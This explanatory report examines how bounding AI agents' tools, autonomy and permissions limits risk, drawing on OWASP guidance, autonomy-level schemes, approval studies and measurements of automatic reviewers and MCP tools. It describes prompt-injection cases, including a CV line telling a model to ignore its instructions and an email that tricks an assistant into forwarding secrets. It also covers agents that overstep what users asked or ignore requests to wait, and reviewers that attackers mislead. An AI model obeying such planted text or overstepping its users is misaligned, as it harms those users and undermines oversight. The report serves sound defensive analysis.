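# Limiting the Risk of AI Agents by Bounding Tools, Autonomy and Permissions Together

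## What are tool breadth, autonomy and permissions, and what is a risk budget?

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions to pursue a goal. For example, an agent can send an email that a chatbot could only draft. It acts through tools, which are functions the model can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself, such as a file, a calendar or a bank account. Many developers now supply tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to find and call them. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected more than 177,000 tools from public MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through this standard.

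An AI agent can do damage through its own mistakes or because an outsider has tricked it. How much damage it can do depends largely on its tool breadth, autonomy and permissions. Tool breadth is the range of actions that the agent's tools make possible. It depends on how general the tools are as well as how many there are, since one tool that runs any command on a computer allows more actions than fifty tools that each look up one kind of record. Autonomy is how far the agent acts without a human deciding or approving each step. Permissions, also called privileges, are authorised operations on particular resources, such as writing to one code repository. An agent exercises its permissions through credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that show a service what their holder may do.

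Many security schemes limit tool breadth, autonomy and permissions together, so that an operator can allow more of one by allowing less of another. Some of them use a risk budget, which is a fixed limit on total risk or exposure. The operator counts the agent's access or actions against this limit.

### One assistant, three settings

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant on GitHub, a site where programmers keep their projects in repositories, to summarise one repository's open issues (bug reports and requests). *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) compares the access this job needs with the access the assistant may well get. The job needs two read-only tools on that one repository. But if the user has logged the assistant in with a "classic" access token that carries the broad repository scope, it can use about 40 tools, including 16 that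 can write, in every repository the user can reach.

The user can change any one of the three quantities without changing the other two. For example, the user can reduce permissions by replacing the classic token with a "fine-grained" one. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, the owner can limit such a token to chosen repositories and specific permissions. With a read-only token, all 40 tools could stay on the assistant's menu, but calls to the 16 writing tools would fail. GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens. However, they cannot yet do some jobs, such as contributing to a public project the user is not a member of, so some people have an ordinary reason to hold a broad token.

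The user can reduce tool breadth by keeping the classic token and hiding every tool except the two for reading. Stein points out that autonomy depends on how someone has configured the system, not on which tools it has. The voice assistants Alexa and Siri come configured to go back to the user at most steps, while a user can set a coding agent such as Claude Code to work through many steps from a single prompt. With the same token and 40 tools, the GitHub assistant could ask before every change or run all night without asking.

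These quantities interact. An agent can delete data only if it has both a tool that can delete and permission to do so. The important thing is the agent's authority, meaning everything it can cause through its tools and credentials, whether or not anyone intended it. Authority is hard to determine from a list of settings because an agent can often reach the same resource in several ways. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser tool plus the user's login, or through a tool that runs code plus the right access tokens. Removing the Drive tool closes only the first route. Parkinson and colleagues add that tool servers may retain tokens and that tools may contain credentials nobody has counted.

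### Excessive agency

The best-known account of how tool breadth, autonomy and permissions lead to harm comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes a ranked list of the ten main security risks in applications built on language models. One entry, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever triggered that output. The trigger may be a model error, a malicious user or a compromised fellow agent. OWASP identifies three root causes of these damaging actions, and at least one is typically present.

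An agent has excessive functionality when it has tools it does not need. For example, a developer who wants an agent to read documents might install an extension that can also modify and delete them. An agent has excessive permissions when, for example, a tool that only needs to read a database connects through an account that can also insert, update and delete records. An agent has excessive autonomy when it can take high-impact actions without a check, such as deleting a user's documents without asking for confirmation.

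OWASP describes a personal assistant that has access to a user's mailbox so that it can summarise incoming mail, but whose extension can also send messages. An attacker emails the user a text that tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it. The attack needs a sending function, permission to send and freedom to send without the user's approval, so removing any one of these would prevent it. The extension could be limited to reading mail, the login to the mail service could be read-only, or the user could be required to review every draft and press "send". This is the best argument for letting one of tool breadth, permissions or autonomy grow while the others stay small, but it holds only for harms that need all three. For example, an agent that misreads a database can give its user a wrong figure without permission to write anything.

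OWASP also recommends capping how many actions an agent can take in a given period, but lists this among measures that limit damage without preventing it.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the August 2026 edition, with the same three causes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. That edition was the first to compare the experts' ranking with a large body of real incidents. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, which supports the project, said in OWASP's announcement (2026) that the experts' judgement and the incident data match most clearly on this risk.

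### Least privilege, confused deputies and prompt injection

The remedy for the first two causes is the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their main reason was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, extend the principle from permissions to tools. They treat every tool an agent can see as temporary authority, so an agent asked to summarise a message should not see the "send" or "delete" tools.

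"The job" is hard to define for an agent because its tasks keep changing. Saltzer and Schroeder were thinking of programs with a fixed purpose, and even for those they warned that changing access while a system runs adds a great deal of complexity. The GitHub assistant's next task may be to fix a failing build, which means writing code, and the one after that may involve another repository. If it always has the permissions to do all its tasks, it has more than it needs for almost any one of them.

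Least privilege also doesn't stop users from making a program misuse the permissions it needs. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates this with a nearly true story. A company's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The compiler overwrote it, and the billing information was lost. The user wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was, and it couldn't distinguish the authority it held for its own purposes from the authority it was using on the user's behalf. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. Limiting the compiler's permission to the statistics file would have saved the billing records, but a user could still have made it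 overwrite the statistics.

Prompt injection exploits the same confusion in language models. Someone places text in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. Engineers fixed a similar weakness in databases, SQL injection, by keeping commands and data strictly apart. A language model does not separate the two, since everything in its prompt is text from which it predicts more text. David C concludes that the problem may never go away entirely and calls these models "inherently confusable". The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that the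 available defences only partly reduce the risk.

David C advises designers setting an agent's permissions to assume the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to its tools. The GitHub assistant reads issues that anyone can write, and Parkinson and colleagues recount a reported attack in which a planted instruction led such an agent to publish its user's private code.

### Three kinds of joint bound

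The claim under test is that a deployment stays safe if its operator bounds tool breadth, autonomy and permissions together, even when one of them is large. "Safe" means that the risk of serious harm stays below a level the owner has accepted. Whether the claim holds depends on what "bounded together" means, and people use the phrase for three different arrangements.

One kind of risk budget is a score, in which the operator grades tool breadth, autonomy and permissions, adds up the grades and sets a maximum. Suppose each grade runs from 0 to 10 and the total may not exceed 15. An agent with an autonomy grade of 9 stays within the limit if its tools and permissions score 3 each. Iyer and Babu use this kind of sum for tools alone, with 0 points for a low-risk tool, 1 for a medium-risk tool and 4 for a high-risk tool, such as one that sends email or transfers funds. If the 16 writing tools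 in the GitHub example all counted as medium-risk, the full menu would score 16 and the two reading tools would score 0. The total would be the same whether the token gave access to one repository or fifty, so a joint score has to grade permissions separately.

Another arrangement forbids certain combinations outright. Parkinson and colleagues call such a limit a ceiling, and their main example is Meta's "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent may have at most two of the following: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and a channel through which it can communicate outward or change things. An assistant that has read public issues and private code may not then post to a public repository. Under a score, lower risk elsewhere could offset the risk of posting, but a ceiling rules it out however limited the assistant's other access is.

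The remaining arrangement, and the risk budget in the strict sense, is an account that the operator draws down as the agent works. A score describes an agent before it starts, so it is the same whether the agent runs for ten minutes or ten days. An account keeps a running total, and when the budget is used up, the agent loses its extra access or has to ask for more. Parkinson and colleagues, who would ration the coding assistant's access by the minute, combine such an account with a ceiling because, they write, the account "limits exposure rather than harm". A disclosure can take seconds and use almost no access time. They would therefore put any authority whose misuse nobody can undo under the ceiling, or require approval for each use.

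### Why autonomy spends a budget

Charging an agent for acting alone may look odd when its tools and permissions stay fixed. The reason is that small risks accumulate. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions without supervision, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, independently of the others. Each action then has a 99.9% chance of passing without serious harm, and the chance that all of them do is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one serious harm is the rest:

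1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or about 63%.

The risk is 1% for 10 actions and 9.5% for 100. To keep the risk of a 1,000-action run to 1%, the operator would have to make each action about a hundred times safer. Supervision by a reviewer who stopped nine in ten harmful actions would cut the risk per action from 0.1% to 0.01%, and the risk of the whole run to about 9.5%.

If the owner accepts a 1% chance of serious harm and each unsupervised action carries a 0.1% chance, the risk budget allows ten actions. Adding the risks slightly overstates the total when actions are independent, and never understates it, however the failures are related. The 0.1% is hard to estimate because nobody can look it up for a new agent in a new setting.

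Assuming that actions are independent is convenient but often wrong. The same model takes all 1,000 actions, and an instruction that an attacker has slipped into its context can influence every later step. Suppose that one run in a hundred has a poisoned document in its context from the start, that each action in such a run has a 10% chance of causing serious harm, and that all other runs are harmless. The average risk per action is still 0.1%, but the chance of any harm in a run of 1,000 actions drops from 63% with independent actions to about 1%, and a bad run now contains around 100 harmful actions. The average number of harms per run is unchanged, but harms concentrated in one run can be far worse than the same number spread out. For example, a team can restore one deleted repository from a backup, but perhaps not if the agent has deleted the backups too.

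Correlated failures are also easier to miss in testing. A tester who puts this agent through 100 full runs has about a 37% chance of never encountering the poisoned document, and would then record a harm rate of zero. An attacker would try to make the agent encounter it more often than once in 100 runs. Failures can also be correlated across agents, because many agents run on the same few models. Stein warns that one faulty update to a widely used model could set off related failures in all of them at once.

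## How is an agent's autonomy graded, and does human approval limit it?

The calculation of accumulating risk was based on a reviewer who stops nine in ten harmful actions. People seem to stop far fewer when an agent asks them to approve every step, and developers have begun to replace human reviewers with software. A scale for how much an agent does alone helps show what this changes.

### Five roles for the user

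Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade an agent's autonomy by the role its developers leave to the user. They illustrate five levels with one agent, which keeps the same model, tools and computer. At every level, the user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

At Level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and does most of it. The agent suggests search queries, summarises reports and completes lines of code, but it takes no action until the user asks it to or approves a suggestion. At Level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, which the user can rewrite, and the two divide the tasks. The user might analyse the data and leave the reading to the agent, and can take over the agent's tasks at any time.

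The agent takes the lead at Level 3, where the user is a consultant. It asks which literature to explore further, and the user can comment, pause it and request changes, but may have no way to edit its output or take over. At Level 4 the user is an approver. The agent displays its plan without waiting for comments and turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs a password or sign-off for a consequential action. The user can specify beforehand which actions need approval. At Level 5 the user is an observer, who can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

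The agent in the example is the same at every level, so its autonomy is a design decision. Feng and colleagues point out that a very capable agent can consult its user before every step, while a weak one can run unattended on simple tasks. They also separate autonomy from "agency", an agent's capacity to act, which depends on its tools. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it may process figures all day with nobody watching. This separation matters for joint limits because if autonomy followed from capability, an operator couldn't limit an agent's autonomy in exchange for giving it wider access.

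### Certifying a level

Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which would state the maximum level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit. The developer would also submit an "autonomy case", a documented argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate, which other developers and agents could read.

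A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to reapply, though minor updates might go through faster. This is sensible, since a tool that can alter a database creates new situations in which the agent should ask a human. But it would also be a burden for developers whose agents pick up new tools through MCP every week, because they would need a new certificate each time.

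Feng and colleagues suggest testing an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as Level 5. If not, a standby user helps a little more in each round until it succeeds, and the kind of help it needed determines its level. This partly measures capability, which the scheme is supposed to leave out. An agent that never consults anyone but often fails would need a lot of help to pass, so it could receive a low level even though it would still act alone in deployment.

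### Controls that rise with the level

Several organisations use levels to decide which controls an agent needs. *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) proposes six, much like the scale for self-driving cars. Reavis heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and offers the scheme for discussion, not as a finished standard. At Level 0 the AI only gives advice. A human approves each action at Level 1 and a whole plan at Level 2. At Level 3 the agent acts alone within boundaries, such as a $1,000 limit on expenses, and refers anything beyond them to a human. At Level 4 humans only watch for anomalies. At Level 5 the agent sets its own goals, which Reavis considers unsuitable for any company today.

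Higher levels require sign-off from more senior people. A business owner could approve a Level 1 agent, while Level 4 would need an executive to accept the risk in writing. Reviews might be yearly at Level 1 and weekly at Level 4. An agent could drop from Level 3 to Level 1 during a security incident.

Levels in one scheme don't match those in another, because Reavis grades how often a human must approve the agent's actions, while Feng and colleagues grade how much the human shapes the work. Reavis would put an agent that plans its own work but needs approval for every action at Level 1. On the scale of Feng and colleagues, the same agent is arguably closer to Level 4, because the user does nothing except approve.

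Reavis doesn't think autonomy alone determines risk, and suggests a grid that plots autonomy against what the agent can do. For payments, the control might be approval of each transaction at Level 1, a limit on batches at Level 2, and limits on amounts and vendors at Level 3. Some combinations might be off limits, such as Level 4 autonomy over financial transactions, but Reavis leaves that choice to each organisation. The Alliance's existing risk score also treats autonomy as one of four factors.

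Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a simpler scheme with four "scopes". AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* illustrates them with an agent that arranges meetings. In Scope 1, the agent looks up free times and a human books the meeting. In Scope 2, it proposes a time and sends the invitation once the user agrees. In Scope 3, it books the best slot without asking for approval. In Scope 4, it acts without a request from anyone, such as when it reads in a meeting summary that six people agreed to meet on Friday and books the meeting. AWS's later guidance for the public sector places an agent in Scope 3 or higher if it can change anything without a human approving that specific action.

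Higher scopes require more controls. A Scope 1 agent needs read-only permissions and fixed workflows. In Scope 2, the operator must verify the identity of human approvers and record their decisions. Scope 3 adds a separate identity for the agent and a log of its reasoning, and Scope 4 adds continuous monitoring of its behaviour.

AWS distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its agency, meaning the range of actions it is permitted and able to take. AWS notes that an agent can have much of one and little of the other, but in its table the two rise together from "none" to "full". Huang, in *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, objects that this single axis merges what an agent can read or write with how closely humans oversee it. The objection is serious for anyone who wants to trade autonomy against agency, because the matrix has no obvious place for a read-only agent that starts itself and runs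 all night.

The first two steps in Singapore's framework for AI agents are to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data at the outset, and then to define checkpoints at which a human must approve, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued the framework in January 2026, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a ministry announcement, describes it as the first of its kind. The Authority updated it in May, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

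The Authority accepts that people can't review everything. Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems* reports that the Authority recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour. The Authority warns of alert fatigue and of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. It suggests auditing how often human reviewers overrule the agent. A reviewer may never overrule the agent because it performs very well or because the reviewer has stopped checking its work.

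OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), tells security teams to work out three things instead of assigning autonomy levels. The "reachable surface" is everything the agent can access, do or send to. The "effective blast radius" is the harm still possible with the controls in place. The "maximum completed effect" is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something independent has to make another decision.

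The guide's example is an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. If a human must approve each reply, the agent can't send one on its own. But approval comes after the agent has read the sensitive records, and it may be able to disclose them by another route. OpenAI therefore advises limiting both what the agent reads and where it can send information. Before letting an agent access or do more, a company should write down how it could fail, what could influence its decisions and which actions need approval.

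### How much autonomy people grant

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, provides evidence on actual practice from two sources. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents. Anthropic could study each of these calls only in isolation. The second is Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where it could follow whole sessions.

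About 80% of the API calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. That is still about 8,000 calls in the sample. At that rate, an agent that made 1,000 calls would take about eight irreversible actions.

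Claude produced these classifications because privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the data. When Anthropic checked the method, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes detected a human who wasn't there. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. Involvement fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler.

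Claude also rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the ratings over clusters of similar actions. Most clusters were low in risk, while autonomy varied widely. Automated checks on whether a system was running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Few clusters scored high on both, but agents planting hidden code to steal access keys scored 8.0 for autonomy and 6.0 for risk. Anthropic suspects that many such cases were security tests.

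The sparse corner doesn't prove that people already trade autonomy against risk, because it would look much the same if risky actions were rare at every level of autonomy. The ratings are also rough. Agents that traded cryptocurrency on their own received an average risk of 2.2, below the 3.6 for agents that responded to fire emergencies and gave fire-safety information. Many of the trades may have been simulated, but Anthropic has no way to determine this. Nearly half of all calls came from software engineering, where people can test the work and often undo it.

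Claude Code users granted the agent more autonomy as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, which supports the view of Feng and colleagues that autonomy doesn't depend on capability alone.

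These figures have quickly become dated. By August 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips all permission checks, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That month, Anthropic began making an automatic reviewer the default on most of its subscription plans. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

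### What people catch when they approve

Under that old default, Claude Code asked its user before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the company's August figure is 97%. These rates don't prove that anyone was careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were harmless. Judging the reviewers requires knowing how many dangerous commands they stop.

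Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command when asked to approve it. The 1,053 participants were paid professionals who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and 143 participants (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

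Such a reviewer provides very little protection over a long run. In the earlier example of 1,000 independent actions, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions lowers the chance of serious harm only from 63% to 58%, and one who catches 5% lowers it only to 61%. One who caught 89% would lower it to about 10%.

The 13.6% figure could differ in other settings. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database is at stake might read more carefully. But people who know they are in a study may also be more attentive than usual. Anthropic had an interest in the result too, because it was launching a product that replaces these prompts. Still, the error would have to be very large for the true figure to be nine in ten.

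Frequent approval prompts can also lead people to remove an agent's limits altogether. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe this among users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex normally works in a sandbox, an enclosed part of the computer with no network access, and asks before doing anything outside it. Some users tired of the prompts and switched to a mode with no enforced limits. Others wrote rules that allowed every command beginning with "python", and a Python program can do almost anything. Anthropic found similar rules among many Claude Code users. Requiring more approvals to limit an agent's autonomy may therefore end up increasing both its autonomy and its permissions.

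Experienced users may continue to supervise an agent after they stop approving each action. Anthropic found that newcomers interrupted Claude Code in 5% of its turns, while experienced users did so in about 9%. The company interprets the higher rate as a sign of active monitoring, and argues that requiring human approval of every action would add friction without necessarily improving safety.

That argument is right about approving every action, but interrupting is a weak substitute when harm happens quickly. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow or doing too much. Anthropic doesn't list preventing something dangerous among the common reasons, though some corrections may have done so. A user who is watching can stop an agent from spending an hour on the wrong bug, but probably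 can't stop it from publishing a password, because they would only see the mistake after the password was out.

Claude Code also stops to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These pauses help, but they depend on the model's judgement, and some agents carry on even after being told to wait.

### Automatic reviewers

If people approve almost everything, a second model might review actions better than they do. In Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic describes it, a classifier model checks risky actions before they run and allows or blocks each one. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no check. Most other actions first go through a fast yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking, and a slower stage that reasons step by step re-examines whatever the filter flags. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool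 calls, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read, so the agent can't persuade it and text that an attacker has planted in a web page never reaches it. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, a human has to step in.

Codex has a similar reviewer for actions outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues report that in a typical set of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of the refused cases, so it had to stop and ask a human only three times instead of 720.

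Tests of these reviewers differ too much to allow a ranking, but they give an idea of how many dangerous actions get through.

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid human testers | One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions | 86% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code auto mode | The same 1,053 commands | 11% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code auto mode, early version | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% | Anthropic |
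| Claude Code auto mode, early version | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Codex Auto-review | Artificial cases of an overeager agent | 9.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Codex Auto-review | Artificial prompt injections | 0.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |

The 17% is probably the most informative of these figures, because it comes from actions Claude attempted during ordinary work. It is also the least precise, because it represents about nine misses in 52, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not asked the agent to overwrite the project's history.

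False alarms are rare. The early version of auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The fast filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of them but missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, so Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions. Codex's reviewer refused 0.9% of the requests that users had approved. Some of those refusals may have been correct, since users can approve requests they should have refused. Cursor, another coding tool, uses a classifier that can open files to check what a command would do. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. They don't report what share of dangerous actions it misses.

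Later tests of auto mode produced better results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it by inserting harmful actions into real coding sessions. Anthropic used the results to strengthen the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of several Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average with all permission checks switched off, so nearly all the resistance in that test came from the models rather than the reviewer.

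Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks in running computer systems, in which auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Because the tasks were chosen to be ambiguous, the 81% rate is weak evidence about everyday use. But many of the risky changes were file edits that never reached the classifier, and Anthropic's own description confirms that edits inside the project are exempt. Anthropic reasons that developers can review those edits later, but that doesn't help if the edited file controls a live system. Codex has a similar gap, since Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewer never checks what the agent does inside the sandbox.

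### Where human approval is worth having

Human approval is still useful. Users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents in the same product. Many of those rejections are surely about taste or technical approach, but people evidently read a plan before they answer. Anthropic introduced the planning mode partly because users tuned out repeated prompts. Approving a plan replaces dozens of approvals of single steps, as at Level 2 of Reavis's scheme. However, the user doesn't see what the agent encounters along the way, including any instruction that an attacker has planted in a document.

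A human also knows things that no classifier can find in a transcript. For example, a user can say immediately whether they meant to delete the remote copies as well. Human reviewers are also independent of the model, whereas Claude Code's classifier is itself a Claude model, so a weakness it shares with the agent could make both fail at once. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which attackers could mislead Codex's reviewer into approving commands, and they caution that the reviewer does not guarantee security. OpenAI's enterprise guide says that such advisory checks should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically. Anthropic calls its classifier arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviews every action carefully, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

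So approval seems to work best when it is rare. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, an agent that asked only about those would interrupt its user eight times in 1,000 actions, few enough for the user to consider each one carefully. Singapore recommends something close to this. But Feng and colleagues note that an agent may not reliably identify which of its actions are consequential, and they worry that a misaligned agent could gradually accustom an inattentive user to approving risky ones. An operator can avoid relying on the agent's judgement by attaching the approval requirement to the tool, so that a person must approve every payment, for example.

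### What a level leaves out

An autonomy level describes who makes a decision, not what the decision can affect. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that when a Codex user switches from manual approval to automatic review, the agent keeps the same sandbox and the same limits on files and network access. Its autonomy goes up a great deal, but it can run the same commands and reach the same data. If the owner of the GitHub assistant instead replaces a token for one repository with a token for fifty, the autonomy level stays the same because the user still approves the same steps, but each careless approval can do much more damage.

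Feng and colleagues give an example of how an autonomy level can mislead. Suppose a safety framework treats an agent as dangerous once it can earn money on its own. A Level 5 agent that does so would count as dangerous, while a Level 4 agent that needs one click from its user would not, even though the two are about equally risky if the user always clicks. OpenAI's "maximum completed effect" comes closer to what an operator needs to know, because it covers everything the agent can do before someone else must decide. To work it out, the operator has to know what the agent's tools can do and what its credentials give it access to.

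## What makes a set of tools broad, and how much access do agents hold?

The number of tools an agent has is a poor guide to what it can do, because a single tool that runs arbitrary code can replace dozens of narrow ones. It also lets the agent write programs for jobs that its other tools don't cover. Browser control is nearly as broad, because an agent that can click and type can do most of what its user can do on any website where the user is logged in.

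Counting tools can also make a set look broader than it is. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, extracted about 1.3 million tool specifications from public MCP servers and grouped them by function. Eighteen of the tools send email through Gmail. An agent with all eighteen can do little more than an agent with one, and removing seventeen would leave it just as able to send email. Across the full collection, 98.5% of the tools have at least one alternative that does the same job.

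### Six kinds of tool

In the study of MCP tools published in March 2026, Stein classifies tools by what they do and where they do it. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. Narrow-purpose tools work in a constrained environment, such as a single company's service. General-purpose tools work in an unconstrained one, such as the open web. Stein gives an example of each combination:

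| | Perception | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow-purpose | Search for tickets on Ticketmaster | Reason through biomedical research questions | Send cryptocurrency through Coinbase |
| General-purpose | Search the internet | Check any website for accessibility | Operate a computer with mouse clicks |

General-purpose action tools add the most to what an agent can do, but the other kinds have risks too. Even if an agent changes nothing when it searches the internet, it reads text written by strangers, which may contain a prompt injection. The Coinbase tool does only one thing, but a mistaken transfer can cause an immediate, irreversible loss.

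Narrow tools are easier to govern than general ones. Stein points out that a tool for sending cryptocurrency has clear risks, while a browser tool can download either a file the user needs or malware. Claude Code users can allow or block a narrow tool by name, but they have to review potentially risky uses of a general one, and people handle such repeated approvals badly.

An operator can't rely on labels to sort an agent's tools in this way. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from a list of 24,135 and found that 58.8% of their tools lacked the optional safety annotations, which can indicate, for example, that a tool only reads data. A tool's code may also access more than its purpose suggests. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, a 2025 analysis of 2,562 MCP applications, found 613 whose code accessed files, and access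 to the operating system and the network was more common.

The set of tools can also change after the operator has checked it. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), almost all the applications that connect agents to MCP servers automatically enable new tools when a server adds them. An agent that could only read repositories might gain a tool for deleting them, and only the limits on its credentials would then prevent a deletion.

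### What developers install

Stein found 73,338 candidate MCP servers on GitHub and Smithery, an MCP server registry, and narrowed them to 19,388 verified servers. These offered 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, classified the tools. Human experts agreed with 81% of its labels for perception, reasoning and action, but with only 72% of its labels for narrow and general purpose, so breadth is hard to judge even for experts. Stein also had monthly download counts for 3,854 of the servers, which offered 42,498 tools.

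Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. Specific software extensions led the rise at first, followed by general-purpose tools for operating browsers and computers. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of all downloads, and 94% of general-purpose server downloads involved action tools. Counting only published tools would have missed most of this, because general-purpose tools made up 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads over the whole period.

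In Stein's sample, software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Tang and colleagues found that 85% of tools serve fields other than software development, which seems to contradict this. Their collection is about seven times larger and comes from 17 marketplaces, while Stein left out servers that nobody had starred on GitHub. But the difference probably comes as much from the categories as from the samples. Stein's IT category covers the design and maintenance of "diverse IT systems", including search and security tools, which another classifier could easily put elsewhere.

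More seriously, download figures count installations rather than tool calls. Stein counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, so a server with 40 tools adds 40 uses even if the agent calls only two. A developer who installs the same server on ten new virtual machines adds to the count ten times, while someone who connects to a remotely hosted server may add nothing. IT tools made up 90% of downloads but about 80% of the uses that Smithery recorded, and Anthropic classified only about half of the calls on its API as software engineering. These measures cover different products, but they suggest that downloads exaggerate the share of software work. For the same reason, the growth in action tools is stronger evidence of what developers install than of what agents do.

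### Judging stakes by occupation

Stein also estimated how much is at stake when agents use action tools. He matched each tool to a task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and then to an occupation that involves that task. O\*NET surveys workers about how their decisions usually affect other people or their employer's image, reputation or finances. Stein treats occupations that score below 50 out of 100 as low-stakes, those from 50 to 75 as medium and those above 75 as high.

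Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance was the main exception, with more tools than expected for such a high-stakes field. The number of public servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

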